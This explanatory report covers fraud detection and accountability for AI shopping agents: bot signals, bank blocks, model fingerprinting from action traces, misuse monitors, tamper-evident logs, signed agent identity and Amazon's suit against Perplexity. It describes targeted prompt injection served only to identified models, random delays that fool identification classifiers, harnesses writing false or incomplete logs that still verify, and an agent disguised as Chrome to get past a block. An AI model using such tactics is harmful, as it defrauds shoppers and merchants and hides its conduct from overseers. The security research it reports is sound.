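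Stripe still uses the older signals elsewhere. Bakouch explains that when Radar blocks a stolen card at one business, it flags the same IP address and device fingerprint across the network, including for bank debits and digital wallets. This works well if the device is the thief's laptop, but if thousands of Muse users share the same machine profile, the flag could affect honest customers at other businesses unless Stripe makes an exception for agents.

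Bakouch also reports that Radar cut suspected fraud by 71% over five months at businesses using Affirm, Cash App, Klarna and PayPal. That result doesn't separate agents from people. It also counts suspected fraud, so it may be circular in the same way as Arkose's figures.

In a white paper, Sardine warns against using agents' early purchases to plan for the future. It says most have so far gone through shops' interfaces, and it expects more to move to ordinary web pages as the public adopts agents. It also expects the customers to change. Early users are enthusiasts who tolerate failures, and some are fraudsters looking for weaknesses, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how the average shopper will behave.

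Sardine sells fraud prevention, so it benefits if shops expect fraud to get worse. Its argument about the route is still sound, because Stripe's result comes from orders with a payment token and a structured message, and a Muse session at an ordinary checkout may provide neither. Muse's rapid growth suggests that the move to web pages has begun, at least for browsing. The changing mix of customers could raise or lower the fraud rate, since more ordinary shoppers would make the early fraudsters a smaller share of customers but would also make later fraudsters harder to spot.

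### What American banks did in October 2026

Banks have been less welcoming. PYMNTS reported in *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) that major American banks were "detecting and deleting" agents inside customers' accounts, and attributed this to a Reuters report about an Axios story. The Axios story, Mills's *Scoop* (2026), is based largely on anonymous sources. It describes banks detecting, blocking and restricting agents, but doesn't mention deleting them. A bank can end a session or refuse a login, but it can't delete software that runs on Meta's servers or a customer's laptop.

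In most of the cases Mills describes, the customer had given the agent permission and a password. The agent was unauthorised because the bank's rules require people to log in themselves. Her sources also mention agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions from the user. It is hard to assess whether those agents lacked instructions, because a bank can see the transfer but not the conversation that led to it. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to distinguish an agent with permission from one that has gained access without it.

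A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but Mills's sources said it had begun blocking third-party agents. Both could be true, since an agent that logs in with its user's permission may not count as rogue. Mills gives no figures for affected accounts or losses.

The banks may have reasons other than fraud to keep agents out. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi bars third-party agents from logging in or making transactions, though customers can still let some outside services read their account data. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would also block agents.

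But banks have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle money to accounts that pay more. 张 gives figures for three banks in *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, a Chinese-language article that draws on the Financial Times. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual profit after tax.

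A bank may block agents for both reasons. An agent with a customer's password could send money to a thief, and bank transfers are often harder to reverse than card payments. But a bank that profits from idle deposits also has a reason to block honest agents, so the blocks are poor evidence of how much fraud agents cause.

### False declines and losses

Gosschalk says that existing bot defences silently stop customers' agents partway through authorised purchases. A customer who doesn't know that her agent was stopped may conclude that the site doesn't work. The controlled tests make this believable, but he doesn't say how often it happens. Sardine warns that agents' failed attempts will later cause customers to be declined when they shop by hand, but this is also a forecast.

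Spreedly routes payments for more than 400 companies. Pincovski (2026), in *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders*, reports that its declines for suspected fraud averaged 31% more per day over the long Thanksgiving shopping weekend in 2025 than on a typical November day. Payment attempts rose by 20%, so the share declined for suspected fraud rose by about 9%. The increase could reflect more fraud, more honest customers behaving unusually, or both. It came about nine months before Meta launched Muse, and Spreedly did not measure declines for agents separately, so the figures don't show whether agents contributed.

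None of these companies or banks reports how many honest agent orders it declined, or compares fraud losses on orders from agents with losses on orders from people. A useful comparison would cover similar goods at the same shops and follow each order until most chargebacks had arrived. Whoever ran it would also need to accept a random sample of the orders that the detector would have declined. Stripe and the large shops could run such a study on agents that identify themselves, but they would count undisclosed agents as people whenever the detector missed them.

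Gosschalk says the business usually bears the loss from a misused agent, and that the legal position is unsettled. Arkose offers its client businesses a $1 million warranty against certain attacks, but the warranty doesn't cover an agent that carries out a task the customer requested and the business's policy allowed. A shop could therefore lose money on an order that Arkose correctly classified as legitimate, for example if the customer disputes the order because the agent misunderstood her.

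Such disputes may become harder to settle. Muse is due to add end-to-end encryption, which will prevent even Meta from reading a user's instructions. Unless the customer shares them, the shop will have to infer what she wanted from the agent's actions.

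## Action sequences: what a record of an agent's steps shows

A shop that has to infer a customer's wishes from her agent's actions may have two records to work with. The shop's own script collects a trace as the agent moves through the pages. The agent's operator, such as OpenAI or Meta, keeps a log on its side. For the walking boots, the two might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Time | Shop's trace | Operator's log |
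|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | – | Instruction: walking boots, size 6, up to £160, send to home address |
| 10:00:40 | – | Checked two other shops, cheapest £155 |
| 10:01:30 | Product page opens | Opened product page, price £140 |
| 10:01:36 | Click on size 6 | Chose size 6 |
| 10:01:43 | Click on "Add to basket" | Added boots to basket |
| 10:02:05 | Text pasted into address field | Entered saved address in Leeds |
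| 10:02:14 | Click on "Pay" | Paid £140 with saved card |

The log is better evidence of misuse because it contains the instruction, but the shop doesn't normally see it.

The shop can edit its trace after the sale, and the agent's side can distort it earlier because the shop's script runs in a browser that the agent controls. The operator has full control of the log, because the harness, the software that turns the model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes, writes it and the operator can change it later.

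An attacker who compromises an agent through prompt injection may not be able to change its log. The planted instruction deceives the model, but the harness that writes the log is ordinary code and would usually keep recording what the model did, including a changed delivery address. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that nobody can trust a compromised agent's log, even after a prompt injection, because the same code takes the harmful actions and writes the log. That seems too broad, though the argument is stronger when the attacker controls the harness or the operator is dishonest.

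### Recognising the model from the trace

*Known By Their Actions*, a study from the University of Oxford, tested whether a website can identify which language model is driving an agent. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted 1,050 tasks in four sets. Two sets were questions to answer from Wikipedia, and two were shopping tasks on Amazon in which the agent filled a basket but didn't check out. All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which gives them screenshots of the page.

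A script on each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes to the millisecond. The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, including the average gap between events (11 seconds in the boots example), the spread of click positions, the depth of scrolling, and the share of key presses that used keys such as Enter or Tab. They then trained an XGBoost classifier to identify the model from these numbers.

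| Task set | Website | Average F1 | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 79% | 96% | 64% |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 75% | 97% | 53% |
| WebShop | Amazon | 74% | 93% | 45% |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 73% | 88% | 58% |

Random guessing would score about 7%. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, so the averages are a better guide to what a website could expect. More capable models were not noticeably easier or harder to recognise.

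The order of the events added little. A neural network that read the events in order, along with the same 41 numbers, had a lower average score than XGBoost on all four task sets.

A short purchase may also end before the classifier has enough data. Average F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, and the boots trace above has only five events. Kang and colleagues' classifier, which also used network data, scored above 0.60 after three requests, but it had the easier task of distinguishing six agents, some crawlers and people.

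### New harnesses, tasks and models

The Oxford researchers repeated the test with six of the models on a second harness, Browser Use, which also gives the model the text of the page. A classifier trained and tested on the same harness scored between 0.80 and 0.83. When it was trained on one harness and tested on the other, it scored between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing among six models. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

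An earlier section suggested that a signal from the model's decisions might persist after a harness update. This result makes that less likely, although replacing a harness is a bigger change than updating one.

The classifier's accuracy also depended on the task and the website. It scored 0.41 or 0.50 when trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on the other, and below 0.30 when trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse. A shop would therefore need traces from its own pages, covering a variety of tasks, but these aren't expensive to collect. The researchers gathered their main data in about three days, paid $2,890 for access to commercial models, and could retrain the classifier in about three seconds.

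Models missing from the training data are a harder problem, and a fraudster who wants to avoid recognition can choose one. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier separated its sessions from those of the 13 models it was trained on. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen session from the unknown model is rated less familiar than one from a known model, so guessing gives 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task set. But Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data, scored 0.38 on WebShop.

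### Random delays and retraining

Timing was the strongest clue to a model's identity. The most useful measures included how much the gaps between events varied, the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action. The researchers therefore inserted random delays between actions. This made a classifier trained on ordinary sessions much less accurate, and longer delays reduced its accuracy further.

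Retraining the classifier on sessions with random delays recovered most of the loss. The delays make timing less informative, but they don't change where a model clicks, how often it follows links or which keys it presses. The retrained classifier gave more weight to these patterns and to the remaining differences in timing.

The researchers also told four models to follow the same browsing procedure, such as starting with one short search and checking the results in order. This lowered the score of a classifier trained on the original prompts from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining the classifier raised its score to 0.96.

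A website can retrain its detector only if it has labelled sessions from the disguised agent, and it may have none if a fraudster has modified the agent privately.

### What a hostile website could do with the same information

Any website can run such a script, and the agent cannot directly detect the identification. *Known By Their Actions* describes how an attacker could use knowledge of which model a visitor's agent runs on. A prompt injection that works on one model may fail on another, so the attacker could choose one known to work on the identified model and show it only to visitors using that model. A security researcher who checked the page with a different model would see nothing wrong. The attacker could also serve pages designed to make an expensive model do unnecessary reasoning, which the user would pay for.

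The researchers didn't carry out these attacks, so their study doesn't show how much more damage an attacker could do by knowing the model. But the possibility gives honest agent companies a reason to make their traces less distinctive, which would also make the traces less useful to shops.

Knowing which model runs an agent would be of limited use to a shop in detecting fraud. The shop could identify a visitor that falsely claims to be ChatGPT Agent, but not a thief who subscribes to the real one.

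### Detecting misuse from the steps

To detect misuse from a sequence, a defender needs some step that would be out of place in an honest task. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, look for such steps in agents with a regular workflow. One of their test agents handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It finds the category of the item, looks up the budget band and purchasing method, and submits the request with the matching tool. The detection method has five steps:

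1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records the input, output and order of every call.
2. From past normal runs, the method works out which tools have to come before others. Tools that can appear in either order go on the same level.
3. It splits each run into shorter units. If B and C are on the same level, a run that calls A1, A2, B and C becomes A1–A2–B and A1–A2–C.
4. A language model summarises similar units as a rule about when the agent may take an action, such as which items and budgets belong with which submission tool.
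5. For a new run, the method first checks the order, so submitting a request before looking up the budget would raise an alarm. If the order is familiar, a second check asks whether the details fit the rule. A request for office chairs that went to the tool for heavy machinery would fail this check.

On the purchasing agent, the method caught 93% of abnormal runs with 94% precision using GPT-OSS-120B. On its own, the same model caught only 49%. *TrajAD* (2026) also found that general-purpose models struggle to recognise abnormal runs. Liu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but their scores are consistent with a test of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. On that assumption, the method wrongly flagged about 6% of normal runs with GPT-OSS-120B, and between 1% and 22% with the other models they tried.

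Even a 6% false positive rate would be high for a shop. In the earlier example, when half of the fraudsters switch to agents, the shop has 49,900 honest agent sessions and 1,000 fraudulent ones. A detector with these error rates would flag about 930 fraudulent sessions and 3,000 honest ones, for a precision of about 24%. This estimate is generous because it assumes fraud always makes the sequence look abnormal. Shopping is also less regular than submitting purchase requests, since a customer may ask her agent to compare six shops one day and reorder socks the next.

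*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested language models that monitor an agent's full conversation, including its tool calls. The tests covered two types of attack, prompt injection and splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Each monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless sessions.

| What the monitor judged | Split-up requests caught | Prompt injections caught |
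|---|---|---|
| The agent's current action, without earlier messages | 78% | 82% |
| The agent's current action, with earlier messages | 94% | 99.7% |
| The combined intent of the conversation | 96% | Could not meet the 10% limit |

The monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged at least 63% of harmless sessions in the injection test. Those sessions also contained planted instructions, but the agent had ignored them. A shop would want a monitor to distinguish between agents that follow such instructions and agents that ignore them, because an agent that reads a malicious advert and still buys the right boots has done nothing wrong.

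The monitors were less good at timing. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completed the harm. For split-up requests, the monitor that judged actions in context timed its alarm well in only 43% of harmful sessions, mostly because it raised the alarm too early. For injections, the figure was 95%. These figures also come from artificial conversations, in which one language model wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools, and they don't show how the monitors would perform against an attacker trying to evade them.

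An operator could use such a monitor to stop a compromised agent before it pays. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) proposes a similar check, which compares each action with the user's original objective. This check would flag a changed delivery address if the customer had asked for delivery to her home.

But no check of this kind will catch a thief who tells an agent to buy a laptop with a stolen card, because the agent does exactly what its user asked. Unusual sequences may still help detect larger-scale abuse, such as one account trying dozens of cards.

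### Protecting a log from later changes

These monitors depend on an accurate log. An operator might have a reason to change it, for instance if a customer demanded compensation for a purchase she hadn't requested.

A hash chain makes a later change detectable. A hash is a short string that software computes from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different string. The harness computes a hash of the first log entry, then includes it when computing the hash of the second entry, and so on:

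h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂).

If the operator changes "up to £160" to "up to £200" in entry 1, h₁ changes and the later hashes no longer match. But an operator that holds the whole log can recompute every hash.

A digital signature on the last hash shows that the holder of a particular key approved that version of the log. It stops outsiders from changing the log unnoticed, but an operator that holds the key can sign a new version. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if an operator runs its own log, others still have to trust the operator, even when the log is supposed to allow only additions.

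An outside timestamp closes this gap. The operator sends the latest hash to an independent service, which signs it together with the time. If the operator rewrites the log a month later, the new hashes won't match the one the service signed. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines signatures and outside timestamps in this way for records of agents' runs.

Hardware attestation checks the software instead of the log. A processor with a built-in key measures the program it has loaded and signs the result, so an outsider can confirm that the operator ran a particular version of the harness. This would expose an operator that had secretly substituted a harness designed to falsify the log, but not a fault in the approved version.

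### A false entry from the start

None of these seals shows that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to Aider, a coding agent, and making it write false records. The records left out the model's reply in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in another 14, and the chain passed verification every time.

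Logs can also be wrong by accident. Dai and colleagues found that another coding agent, SWE-agent, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs, even though they ran it unmodified. When a model requested several actions at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Attestation would not have revealed the gaps, because it would have confirmed only that the software was the official release.

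A log alone can't prove that an agent bought only what the customer allowed if the harness can leave purchases out of it. Suppose an agent buys boots and socks with the customer's permission. In another case, it also buys a gift card without permission, and the harness omits that purchase from the log. The two logs are identical, and their hashes and signatures verify, so an auditor who sees only the log can't tell the cases apart. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a more general version of this result.

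It's easier to disprove a claim that an agent made no unauthorised purchases than to prove it. An auditor with a complete list of authorisations can disprove it by finding one purchase the list doesn't cover. To prove it, the auditor needs an outside record that would have included every purchase. A card statement does this for payments on one card, but it won't show purchases made with store credit.

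Careful reading doesn't reliably show whether a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place each, one of the language models they used as examiners detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. A panel of people detected 37%.

An independent record worked much better. Software outside the harness recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. The researchers compared this record with the harness's log in both directions to find missing and invented entries. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. On 84 unaltered records, the search for invented entries raised no false alarms, while the search for missing entries flagged 15, all because SWE-agent had left something out of its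 log.

### Matching the log with the shop and the bank

For a purchase, the shop and the bank already keep records outside the operator's control. Suppose an investigator compares all three:

| Agent's log | Shop's receipt | Bank's record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots to Leeds, £140 | Boots to Leeds, £140 | £140 | The records agree |
| Boots to Leeds, £140 | Boots to Hull, £140 | £140 | The log or receipt has the wrong address |
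| Two pairs, £140 each | One pair, £140 | One payment of £140 | The log has an extra entry |
| No entry | Gift card, £100 | £100 | The log is incomplete, or somebody else used the card |
| Customer approved £140 | No record of approval | No record of approval | Nobody outside can confirm it |

The investigator should match each receipt to only one log entry. In *Hearsay*, an attacker got 35 invented entries past the first version of the check by copying genuine sentences. A version that counted each genuine sentence only once, with one line of code corrected, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

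Shops' and banks' records would cover less of an agent's log than the ledger did in that experiment. The ledger covered everything that passed between the harness and the model, while a shop and a bank see only their part of a purchase. Their records can show that a price or address in the log is false, but they can't confirm what the customer told her agent.

The shop may also have a reason to lie. If it sends the wrong boots and signs a receipt for the right ones, the bank's record will still match the receipt, because the price is the same. Delivery records or the customer's photographs would be more useful.

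A signed receipt would make it harder for a shop to change its account later. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) points out that a log entry can't prove the other party received a message. Proof requires a receipt signed by the receiver. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already requires shops to sign the checkout they offer, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), but the signature doesn't show that the basket matched the customer's request. A mandate, which a later section covers, is meant to record what the customer authorised.

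Figuera proposes Sello, a system in which every service the agent uses signs a receipt with its own key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a log that independent witnesses also sign. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because no services were using Sello when Figuera described it in May 2026, and shops had no particular incentive to start.

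Sello also can't guarantee a complete record. An agent may use a service that doesn't issue receipts, or the log's operator may return only some of them. A service can also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt.

Cross-checking an agent's log against the shop's signed receipt and the bank's record makes forgery harder for a dishonest operator. The operator can easily falsify its own log, but it would need an accomplice, a stolen key or a real payment to make the other two records agree. A thief who uses an honest operator's agent to buy something with a stolen card doesn't need to forge any of these records, because all three can truthfully describe the purchase.

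### The privacy cost of sharing logs

The log of the boots purchase contains information that the customer may not want the shop to have. If the shop learns before the sale that she would pay £160, it has a reason not to offer her the boots for £140. It could also learn which competitors she considered. The log of a longer task might include medical purchases or private messages.

Most of this isn't needed to settle a dispute. Zhao recommends that the outside record contain only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on who can see them and how long they are kept. For the boots, these might be the item, price, delivery address, time and authorisation. The operator could keep the rest and disclose an entry only if a dispute made it relevant.

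Hash chains can support this kind of limited disclosure. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the operator can delete the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping the hashes, and the chain still verifies. Sello also hides the contents of receipts, but its public log shows which service signed each one. Anyone who obtains the agent's authorisation token can also find the receipts linked to that token.

Monitoring reduces privacy even if nobody shares the log with a shop. Pramod and colleagues call it a form of surveillance. In their tests, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of sessions on most models, even when the agent had refused a harmful request before doing anything harmful. If flagged sessions go to human reviewers, they may read many private conversations in which the agent did no harm.

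The end-to-end encryption planned for Muse would limit this sort of review. In a dispute, a customer could release the entry with her instruction and keep the rest private, but she could also dishonestly withhold that entry to hide that she had asked for the boots.

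## Signed agent identity: what a signature proves

A shop can compare logs and receipts after a disputed purchase, but it has to accept or decline the order while the agent is at the checkout. Knowing which company runs the agent would help it decide. An agent can give a name in its user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send with every request, but any program can send any name. IP addresses aren't much better, because many agents run on rented servers and the address identifies the servers' owner.

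Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an operator back up its agent's name with a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026) of Cloudflare and Google, sets out the current version. It is a September 2026 working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires in March 2027 and may change before then. Some companies already use earlier versions.

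### From the key to the checkout

The operator has two matching keys. Only somebody with the private key can make a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

1. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a standard address on its own website.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software chooses which parts to sign, adds the current time and an expiry time, and computes the signature with the private key.
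3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of the parts it covers and the address of the operator's website.
4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the key directory unless it already has a recent copy.
5. It finds the right key, checks the signature against the request it received, and checks that the expiry time hasn't passed. If anyone has altered a signed part, the check fails.

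For the walking boots, a simplified request might look like this:

```
POST /checkout
Host: boots.example
Content-Digest: 9fA1...   (a hash of the order)
Signature-Agent: agent.example
Signature-Input: covers the method (POST), host, path,
                 Content-Digest and Signature-Agent;
                 created 10:02:14; expires 10:03:14;
                 key k7Q2; nonce x93f; tag web-bot-auth
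Signature: mB4t...
```

The order, with the size, price and delivery address, follows these lines. The signature protects it only because the agent included a hash of it, which Meunier and Major don't require. They require the agent to sign only the shop's name and the operator's address, so somebody who copied such a signature from a request for a product page could attach it to an order at the same shop. A shop that accepts signed orders should insist on a signature that covers the order.

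Copying a signature isn't easy, since encryption hides the request on its way to the shop. But an attacker might find one in a badly protected log, or copy one from a server they control that passes requests along.

The expiry time limits how long a copied signature is useful. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, while the signature above lasts a minute. A shorter limit is safer, but it will sometimes reject honest agents whose clocks are wrong.

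The nonce is a value that the agent uses only once. The shop records each nonce and rejects any request that repeats one, even a copy that arrives only ten seconds later. Nonces are optional in Web Bot Auth, partly because a large shop has to keep one record across all its servers. If two servers check the record at the same moment, both may accept the request.

### What the shop learns

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at the operator's address signed the covered parts of the request. It also lets the shop recognise the operator next time, even if the operator replaces its key, because the address stays the same. But anyone can set up a website and publish a key. To connect the address to a company it can hold responsible, the shop needs a registry that has checked the operator.

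| What the shop wants to know | Signature alone | Signature and a trusted registry |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody with the operator's key sign this? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this the same operator as last time? | Yes, unless the website has changed hands | Yes, if the registry is up to date |
| Which company is responsible? | No, only which website publishes the key | Yes, if the registry checked properly |
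| Did the customer ask for this purchase? | No | No |
| Is the purpose honest? | No | No |
| Is the agent free of an attacker's instructions? | No | No |

If a compromised agent changes the delivery address, its software still signs the order. The signature is valid because nobody altered the order after the agent signed it.

An agent may also rent a browser from another company. Meunier and Major let both companies sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. That proves the browser company forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent's operator had authorised the browser company to act for it.

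Sometimes the shop can't check a signature, for instance because the operator's website is down and the shop has no stored copy of the key. One outage can affect all of an operator's agents at many shops, so a shop that treated failed lookups as forgeries could decline many honest customers within minutes. Meunier and Major advise shops to treat "unverified" as a separate result from "valid" and "invalid".

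### Visa's registry and the know-your-agent plan

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth and adds a registry of agents Visa has approved. Shops, or the companies that handle their traffic, check signatures against this registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

Under the protocol, the agent also tells the shop whether it has come to look up a product's details or to buy it, according to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* states that the agent can pass on information identifying the customer and her means of payment, and that each signature is valid only once. The customer information could be the most useful part for fraud detection, because a trustworthy identifier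 would let the shop connect the order to years of earlier purchases. The stated purpose is weaker evidence, because a compromised agent would also say that it has come to buy.

Visa has published specifications and sample code, but said at the launch that the first specifications applied to its own network. Rubail Birwadker, a Visa executive, told VentureBeat that the protocol was "no-code functionality" for shops. That seems optimistic for a shop that does its own checking, because Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* requires the shop to rebuild the signed text from the request before checking the signature.

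Mastercard has a separate protocol, Verifiable Intent, and Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, has the Agentic Mobile Protocol. An operator that wants its agent to work with all three companies may have to satisfy three sets of rules. On 10 September 2026, the three companies announced that they would try to make their systems work together under the name "know your agent", after the know-your-customer checks that banks run on people opening accounts.

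Ant International, Mastercard and Visa aim to make it easier to register and identify an agent across networks, while each network keeps its own checks and decisions, according to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026). Visa's approval of an agent therefore wouldn't oblige Mastercard to accept it. The work covers payments in Singapore and runs through BuildFin.ai, a platform that the country's central bank convened, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. The announcement came without specifications, a governing body or a timetable, as Vaughn notes in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, so shops can't yet use the system to check agents.

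### What it costs to get a valid signature

In the earlier forging-cost example, a signal that raised a thief's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points was worth £35 on a pair of boots. Suppose a valid signature has the same effect. A thief can get one in several ways. The costs below are invented.

Stealing a well-known operator's key might cost £20,000. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key at once. The operator can remove it from the directory, but shops may go on accepting it until their stored copies of the directory expire, which takes 24 hours in Meunier and Major's sample directory. If the thief places 2,000 orders in that time, the key costs £10 per order and the theft is profitable. If shops refresh their copies every hour, the thief can place only about 83 orders at the same pace, at about £240 each. This assumes that the operator notices the theft immediately. If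 the operator takes a week to notice, the refresh time hardly matters, and shops would have to rely on noticing a sudden jump in the operator's orders.

A fraudster doesn't need to steal an operator's signing key, because they can become an operator and sign with their own. A domain name costs about £10, so nobody should trust an agent just because it has a valid signature from an unknown website.

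A registry adds to the cost of fraud only what a thief must spend to pass its checks. If a thief can register a shell company for £2,000 and place 500 fraudulent orders before the registry removes it, each order costs £4. The registry could ask every operator for a £20,000 deposit and keep it if the operator commits fraud. Each order would then cost the thief £44, more than the £35 gain. An honest operator would get its deposit back and lose only the interest, perhaps £1,000 a year. But a volunteer who maintains an open-source agent may not have £20,000.

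Well-protected keys and strict registration don't help against a thief who subscribes to an honest operator's agent. A £20 subscription used for 40 orders costs 50p per order, and every signature is genuine. An attacker who plants instructions for the agent on a web page doesn't need a subscription.

The shop could block the operator, but if 20 of the operator's 10,000 monthly orders are fraudulent, the shop would also turn away 9,980 honest ones. The threat of a block is probably more useful than a block, since it gives the operator a reason to watch its users. Without signatures, the shop might not know which operator to complain to.

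The operator could also tell the shop which orders come from the same account. It might give each customer a different pseudonym at each shop and include it in the signed part of the request. A shop could then limit new pseudonyms to one order. Each fraud would need a new £20 subscription, which is still less than £35 but forty times the previous cost. Two shops couldn't match their records by pseudonym, though they might still match them by name or address.

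### Amazon and Perplexity

Signing is optional, and few operators do it so far. Amazon thinks shopping agents should have to identify themselves and has been arguing about this in court with Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser.

Perplexity's Comet agent identifies itself to websites as Google Chrome. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier against the agent in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed how the agent identified itself. In October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025), and in November it sued under federal and Californian computer hacking laws. Perplexity called the legal threat "bullying" and an attack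 on users' choice, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order requiring Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site. An appeals court put the order on hold and then threw it out on 4 August. Judge Smith explains the reasoning in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

The federal law applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court treated the agent as a tool, so it had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer was using it to access Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but on the evidence before the court, those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the agent's help. It added that courts must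 read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks in its expert's statement involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide. Smith limits it to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts of the case, and notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling may also protect a cloud-based agent like Muse less, because Meta's machines contact the shop's servers and the argument that only the customer's computer does so wouldn't apply. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, similarly describes the ruling as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

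On 10 September the appeals court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the latest reported step. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. New facts could matter, because the court expressly left open what it would decide on a different record. The courts have not yet settled whether a shop's terms can oblige an agent to identify itself.

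Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

### The case for and against compulsory disclosure

Amazon's security argument has some merit, because a compromised agent inside a customer's account can place orders. A shop that knows an agent is present could ask the customer to confirm a new delivery address. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, on the blog Educated Guesswork, replies that ordinary browsers also have security flaws that let attackers take over accounts, and asks whether Amazon worries about browser makers too. The damage is comparable, but if planting instructions for an agent on a web page turns out to be much easier than finding a browser flaw, attackers will do it more often, as the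 post acknowledges.

Disclosure also makes it easier to shut an agent out. Amazon wants agents to "operate openly" and to respect a shop's decision not to take part, so an agent that identifies itself may then be blocked. Amazon has commercial reasons to refuse agents. It sells advertising in its search results, which an agent can ignore by ranking products according to what the customer wants. It also launched its own AI agents in 2025. As with the banks that block agents, it's hard to tell how much of the refusal is about fraud.

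In a post on Educated Guesswork, a writer who used to work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, argues that a browser should serve its user even when the website would prefer otherwise. People already use software that blocks adverts or translates pages without asking the site. The post also defends copying Chrome's user-agent string. Websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, which is why Chrome's own string mentions Mozilla and Safari.

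Web Bot Auth weakens this last defence, because an agent can identify itself in the signature and still send Chrome's user-agent string so that pages display properly. Perplexity could do this, but it would risk Amazon blocking it.

Signing is also harder for an agent that runs on the customer's computer. If the operator puts the private key in the software, any customer might extract it. If the operator keeps the key on its own server, the agent has to get a signature from the server before each request, and the operator learns which sites the customer visits. These problems may be one reason ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers, signs its requests while many local agents don't.

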